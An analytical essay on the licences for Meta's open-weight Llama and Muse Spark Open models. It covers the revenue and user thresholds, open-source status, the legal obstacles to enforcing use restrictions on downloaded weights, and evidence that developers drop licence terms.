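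According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), a company that charges customers for access to a copy of the model on its own servers needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the figure as $20 million a month, a threshold twelve times as high. An earlier licence for the Chinese model Kimi K2 used $20 million a month, so Lambert may have confused the two licences, and the annual figure seems more likely.

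| Term | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Llama Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in March 2025 | Nobody | Sellers of hosted access with over $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| Prohibited uses | Acceptable Use Policy | None | Acceptable use policy; bans include military and critical infrastructure uses |
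| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Training other models on outputs | Allowed; name must start with "Llama" if released | No restriction | Legally unclear, according to Lambert |

The revenue clause largely reverses which companies need Meta's permission. Under the Muse terms as Riley describes them, a social network of any size can put the model in its own app without asking, while a specialist hosting firm needs an agreement once its revenue is high enough. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta wanted a share when cloud companies resold its models, and the revenue clause fits that explanation much better than the Llama clause did. It also suggests that Meta now worries less about helping its rivals in social media.

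Meta's choice of licences makes commercial sense. Many people can run a 30-billion-parameter model on their own hardware, so Meta has little hosting income to protect from a model that size. Muse Spark Open needs far more memory. Meta demonstrated it on two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them, so most users will probably rent access from a company such as Together AI or Fireworks.

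The Muse Model License still fails the Open Source Definition because it treats large hosting companies differently from everyone else and prohibits whole fields of use. OSI does not appear to have responded publicly to either Muse release, but Lambert made the same objection about the use policy. The licence would probably not qualify for the EU exemption either, because the Commission also rules out separate commercial licences for specific use cases. Muse Spark Open may in any case count as a model with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, placed frontier releases generally in that category. Only 42 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, so by the usual estimate it would cross the Act's threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens.

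The terms on outputs may matter more to developers than whether a model is called open source. Lambert reads the Muse Spark Open licence as extending its conditions to the model's outputs and derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use the model to generate synthetic data. Meta settled that question for Llama in 2024, when it allowed developers to train other models on Llama's outputs if they included "Llama" in those models' names. Lambert thinks complicated custom licences are an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back, though he concedes that licences have not decided which models people adopt so far. Meta has also kept the old terms. Its developer site lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models, so a developer choosing among Meta's open-weight models now has to compare three kinds of licence.

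## Whether limits on misuse can be enforced on downloaded weights

All of these licences except Apache 2.0 restrict what people may do with a model, but the restrictions have force only if Meta can act on a breach. Suppose a marketing firm in Ohio runs Llama 3.2 on its own servers and uses it to write fake hotel reviews, which the Acceptable Use Policy forbids. To stop the firm, Meta has to learn about the reviews, work out who is responsible, win a legal claim and get an effective remedy, and it could fail at any of these steps.

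### Finding out

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use its model and close their accounts. OpenAI banned a developer in January 2024 over a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, as the Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley recount in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

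According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of Llama on other people's machines, or in services that other companies build with it, unless someone publishes the material or sends it to Meta. It relies on other people to report policy violations by email. A hotel owner may suspect that a review is fake, for example, but would not think to tell Meta without knowing that Llama wrote it.

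Technical tools don't help much yet. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support use restrictions, but in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* they call the tools for checking compliance "severely lacking". Software that scans public code can show that a project uses a particular model, but it is much worse at showing what the project uses the model for. McDuff and colleagues hope that watermarks, which hide a signal in a model's outputs, will eventually help. With open weights, though, a watermark works only if the people running the model leave it in place.

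If a former employee reports the Ohio firm, Meta may still have trouble proving where the firm got its copy. On its official download pages, Meta asks people for personal details and makes them accept the licence, but this identifies only the first recipient, who may pass the weights on. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing. If the firm downloaded one of these re-uploaded copies of Llama, Meta has no record of the download.

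### Suing for breach of contract

A contract claim needs an agreement between Meta and the firm. Someone who clicked "I Accept" has almost certainly made one under US law. Meta's licence also treats use of the model as acceptance, but most US courts expect people to have had reasonable notice of the terms. A firm that downloaded its copy from a page with no licence could argue that it never agreed to the terms. Meta might have a claim against whoever removed the licence, but that claim would not stop the reviews.

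Even if the firm did click, Meta would have to show what the breach cost it. Llama is free, so the firm has not avoided a fee, and any harm to Meta's reputation from fake hotel reviews would be hard to quantify. The user threshold is easier to enforce in this respect, because a giant company that used Llama without asking would have avoided a payment that a court could try to estimate.

Federal copyright law may also override the contract. This doctrine, called preemption, is meant to stop a company from using state contract law to give itself a copyright that Congress withheld. Courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms of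 service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, and the court thought it was trying to control copying by contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California, where Meta would have to sue, rejected similar claims by the social network X over the scraping of its users' posts.

Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to threaten limits on competition the most, because these look like an attempt to control copying. They put rules about naming derived models in the same group. They think the ban on fake reviews is more likely to survive, since it concerns deception. If they are right, courts could enforce some of Meta's safety terms even if they reject its commercial terms, although they think vague safety terms would also be hard to enforce.

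### Suing for copyright infringement

Copyright would suit Meta better than contract law because it binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

US copyright requires a human author. The engineers who train a model choose the data and the method, but not the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to instructing an artist, which the US Copyright Office does not regard as authorship when the artist is a machine. They also argue that weights are functional, and copyright does not cover a process or method of operation.

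The best argument that copyright protects the weights is that it already protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their answer seems right as a description of training, but a court might still be reluctant to leave such an expensive product unprotected. Meta probably does own copyright in the software it supplies for running Llama, but that would not help much, since the firm can run the weights with someone else's software.

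Even if a court holds that copyright protects the weights, breaking a licence term infringes that copyright only if the permission to copy depended on the term. Lawyers call such a term a condition and an ordinary promise a covenant. Breaking a covenant leads only to a contract claim, which has the problems described above.

The leading case on the difference between conditions and promises in a licence is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned free software for controlling model trains. The licence let people copy and change the software provided that they credited its authors and identified their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing this. The trial court treated the terms as promises, but the appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" normally creates a condition under California law. Robert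 Jacobsen, who ran the project, could therefore sue for copyright infringement even though he had given the software away.

California law also governs the Llama licence, but Meta's wording is less helpful. Meta grants permission in one clause and says in another that use "must comply" with the law and adhere to the policy, which reads more like a promise than a condition. The user threshold is closer to a condition, because a company above it is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta agrees. Another difficulty is that a 2010 appeals ruling about the game World of Warcraft requires a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, and a ban on fake reviews has little to do with copying.

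Meta could try to avoid this argument by ending the firm's licence first. The firm would then have no permission to make further copies, and loading a model into a computer's memory may count as making one. But this works only if copyright covers the weights.

### What Meta could get

Misuse does not automatically terminate the firm's licence, and the firm has to delete Llama only once Meta terminates it. The agreement gives Meta no right to inspect the firm's computers or to demand proof of deletion. Termination also doesn't affect the licence of anyone who received a copy from the firm and accepted the terms, because they have a separate agreement with Meta.

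A judge could order a firm to delete its copies of the weights, and a business with an office and a bank account in Ohio would probably obey, but nobody can recall the copies that other people hold.

Meta had this problem with its first LLaMA model, which it meant to share only with approved researchers. About a week after the announcement in February 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them. The sender of such a notice asks the host to remove material that infringes copyright, without needing a court ruling first. The person who posted the material can object, and the host then normally restores it unless the sender sues within 10 to 14 business days. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. Whether Meta owns a copyright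 in its weights was therefore left unresolved.

The clearest breach of the use restrictions came to light on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had fine-tuned the model on military dialogues and meant the tool to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. The breach was easy to detect and trace because the researchers had described the work in a paper under their own names. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also said that a single outdated model was unimportant given how much China was spending on AI. Meta could do little more than object, because the researchers already had the weights and a Chinese military institute has no reason to obey a Californian court.

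DeepSeek appears to have broken the licence's rule that the names of derived models must begin with "Llama". In January 2025 it fine-tuned two Llama models on text from its own R1 model and released them as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek's documentation acknowledged that the original models came under Meta's licences, but the company put an MIT label on the release. The label is a more serious problem than the names, because a developer who relies on it may not realise that the user threshold and the Acceptable Use Policy still apply. Meta does not appear to have objected publicly, and it would have had little to gain, because the names already credit Llama.

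There is no public record of Meta suing over any of the Llama terms. In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. They suggest that AI companies have reasons to avoid a test case. Meta trains its models on text from the web, so a ruling that strengthened terms of service could help websites sue it, but weakening them would also hurt Meta, which uses such terms to keep others from scraping Facebook and Instagram.

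### How often developers drop the terms

DeepSeek's label is part of a wider pattern. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face and the applications from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers searched the code for commands that load each model, then compared the licence labels at each step.

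One study groups the Llama licence with other machine-learning licences, most of which restrict use. Applications built on models with these licences kept them in only 4.2% of cases, and in 78% of cases the application had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. For example, of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, and had a known licence, 314 carried no machine-learning licence. Permissive licences, by contrast, were kept all the way from dataset to application 95% of the time.

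The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. But an earlier audit by the same team, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), included popular models whether or not they declared it, and found an even lower rate. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences to applications kept such a licence.

These figures do not mean that 96% or more of the applications break their licences. An application on GitHub often contains no weights, only code that downloads them from Hugging Face when it runs. The programmer may put any licence on that code, and without the weights, the duty to supply Meta's agreement may not apply. The studies are better evidence that the warnings disappear. Someone who installs an application with an MIT label has no reason to suspect that the model it uses comes with a list of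 prohibited uses.

The evidence on fine-tuned models comes closer to measuring actual breaches, because a fine-tuned Llama still contains Meta's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one model derives from the other. The licence changed in 15% of the pairs, mostly from restrictive licences, including several versions of Llama's, to more permissive ones. The other 85% kept the same licence, a much better record than for applications. But the figure covers all licences, and many of those models had permissive terms to begin with.

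Developers neglect permissive licences as well as custom ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined applications built on permissively licensed models that came with the proper legal notices. Fewer than 6% of the applications kept those notices, although copying a short text file is one of the easiest duties a licence can impose. Developers are unlikely to take more care over Meta's longer terms.

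### The case for use restrictions

Advocates of responsible AI licences, which let people share a model but prohibit harmful uses, think the restrictions are still worth having. McDuff and colleagues argue that they promote transparency and accountability, and that many developers want them. Of the roughly 650,000 licensed models they found on Hugging Face, about 12% had licences with use restrictions, a category in which they include Llama's. An online tool built by McDuff and colleagues was also used to create more than 300 custom licences in 14 months, despite little publicity. These figures show that developers like to set such rules, but they don't measure whether users follow them. McDuff and colleagues concede that without better tracking tools, cynicism about the licences might grow.

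A stronger argument is that a restriction can work without a lawsuit. An electric company's lawyers read licences, so the company is unlikely to run its grid on Llama once they have seen Meta's ban on that use. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may comply to avoid costly litigation, and that people tend to feel bound by contracts even when a court would not enforce them. The terms also help companies that host models. If someone uploads a version of Llama and advertises it for fraud, Hugging Face can cite the licence as a reason to remove it, without having to prove a crime. Private terms can also prohibit conduct that the US government is not allowed to ban, such as much hate speech.

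Henderson and Lemley reply that the terms deter the wrong people. Careful researchers may avoid testing a model's safeguards because Meta's policy forbids removing them, while a fraudster ignores the policy. They would rather have legislatures and courts deal with harmful acts directly. In August 2024, for example, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The city did not need Meta's permission or anyone's licence to sue. Likewise, an authority pursuing the Ohio firm for deceiving travellers would not need to know which model wrote the reviews.

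Both sides are partly right, because they mostly have different users in mind. The restrictions probably do influence established companies, and Meta loses little by keeping them. They are a poor safeguard against people who intend harm, though Meta has presented them as one. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta replied that its Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

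### Checks before release

Meta can also try to make the model safer, but people who download the weights can remove its safety training. Meta's decisions are therefore most effective before the release, while it still holds the only copies.

Meta has recently used that power. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, and in May its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called the model unsuitable for open release. In October Meta released an open version, Muse Spark Open, after giving it extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Meta said that it had tested this version for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report later.

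Withholding a dangerous model can stop people against whom a licence could not be enforced. The researchers who built ChatBIT could ignore Meta's ban on military use, but they could not have fine-tuned a model they did not have. Withholding a model also means Meta does not have to detect misuse or prove a claim. The protection depends on keeping the weights secure, as the 2023 leak showed.

The extra training is a weaker protection. It should prevent some accidental harm and make casual misuse harder, even when the user has never read the licence, but a determined user can undo it. The most important question is whether the model would be too dangerous without its safeguards. Meta reports "strong safeguards" in its announcement but does not address that question. Meta also sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has met them. If it judges wrongly, it can take down the download page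 but cannot recall the copies people already have.
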